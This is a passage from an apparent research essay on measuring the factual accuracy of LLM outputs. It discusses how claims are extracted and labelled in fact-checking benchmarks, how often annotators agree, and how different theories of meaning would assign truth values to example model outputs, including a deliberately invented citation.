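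Splitting can also change what a claim seems to mean. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulating AI and mark it false. They test whether adding the missing context would change the verdict. With Google searches as the evidence, about 81% of Claimify's claims gave satisfactory results on this test, compared with about 78% for three other methods. Adding context can also introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore, one of those three methods, sometimes added information that wasn't in the original text.

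The labels on these tests also differ in meaning. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared 98,020 claims from Google's AI summaries with the pages that the summaries cited, and found that 11.0% lacked consistent support. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and didn't address 7.0%, though claims they didn't address could still be true. The other 1.4% were labelled "ambiguous", which meant that the sources conflicted, not that the claim had two readings.

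How we score claims without evidence matters as much in a real test as in the example with ten claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,913 claims from chatbots' answers to Japanese questions. The evidence supported 929 claims, refuted 250 and was insufficient for 559. They classed the remaining 175, such as subjective opinions, as claims that can't be true or false. The refuted claims are 13% of the total but 21% of those that the evidence settled. If we leave out the 175 and count insufficient evidence as an error, the error rate is 47%. VeriScore also counts unsupported claims as errors, so a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. VeriScore would probably count a claim about an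 invented paper as an error, while Niwa and colleagues would probably label the evidence insufficient.

Human markers often disagree too. Two researchers who worked with Amatya independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.50. Both judged that 24 of the supposed claims weren't claims at all. On a similar scale, *NewsBench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.39 among experts who checked claims in AI-written news, and more senior experts made the final decisions. Xu and colleagues reached 0.94 on a sample of 100, but their annotators had the easier task of judging whether particular pages supported a claim.

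Some of this disagreement is about the evidence, and some is about what a claim means. In *FECT* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated claims about customer service calls. They could agree that a customer was satisfied if the conversation implied it, but they could not agree on whether a customer who had expressed concern was "frustrated". Combining annotators' labels can hide such problems. Niwa and colleagues kept the label "unclear" only if all three annotators chose it, so a claim that two annotators found uninterpretable counted as supported if the third thought the evidence supported it. Test designers could ask annotators to write down how they interpret a claim before judging it, which would show whether they disagreed about the facts or had checked different claims.

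### Four outputs under the main theories

The table below assumes that there is a spider in the footwear, that the car's luggage space is empty and that nothing in the conversation indicates which "boot" is relevant. The Halvorsen and Pike paper doesn't exist. Like Luke, the model that produced the sentence about Peano had no other information about him. In the last column, the output has no truth value, and each entry gives the mark for the output's ersatz meaning.

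| Output | History of use fixes content | Dominant source fixes reference | The model's intentions fix content, if it has them | No content (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is the capital of Spain" | True | True | True | True |
| "There is something in the boot" | Unsettled, unless the model selected one sense | Unsettled, unless the information came from one of the two places | True if it meant the footwear, false if it meant the car | Depends on the reading that the marker chooses |
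| "Halvorsen and Pike (2019) found that naps improve memory" | False or no value | False or no value, unless most of the details come from a real paper | False or no value | Wrong, because it would mislead a reader |
| "Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete" | False | Arguably true, because it is about Gödel | False, if the model meant the person its source named | False |
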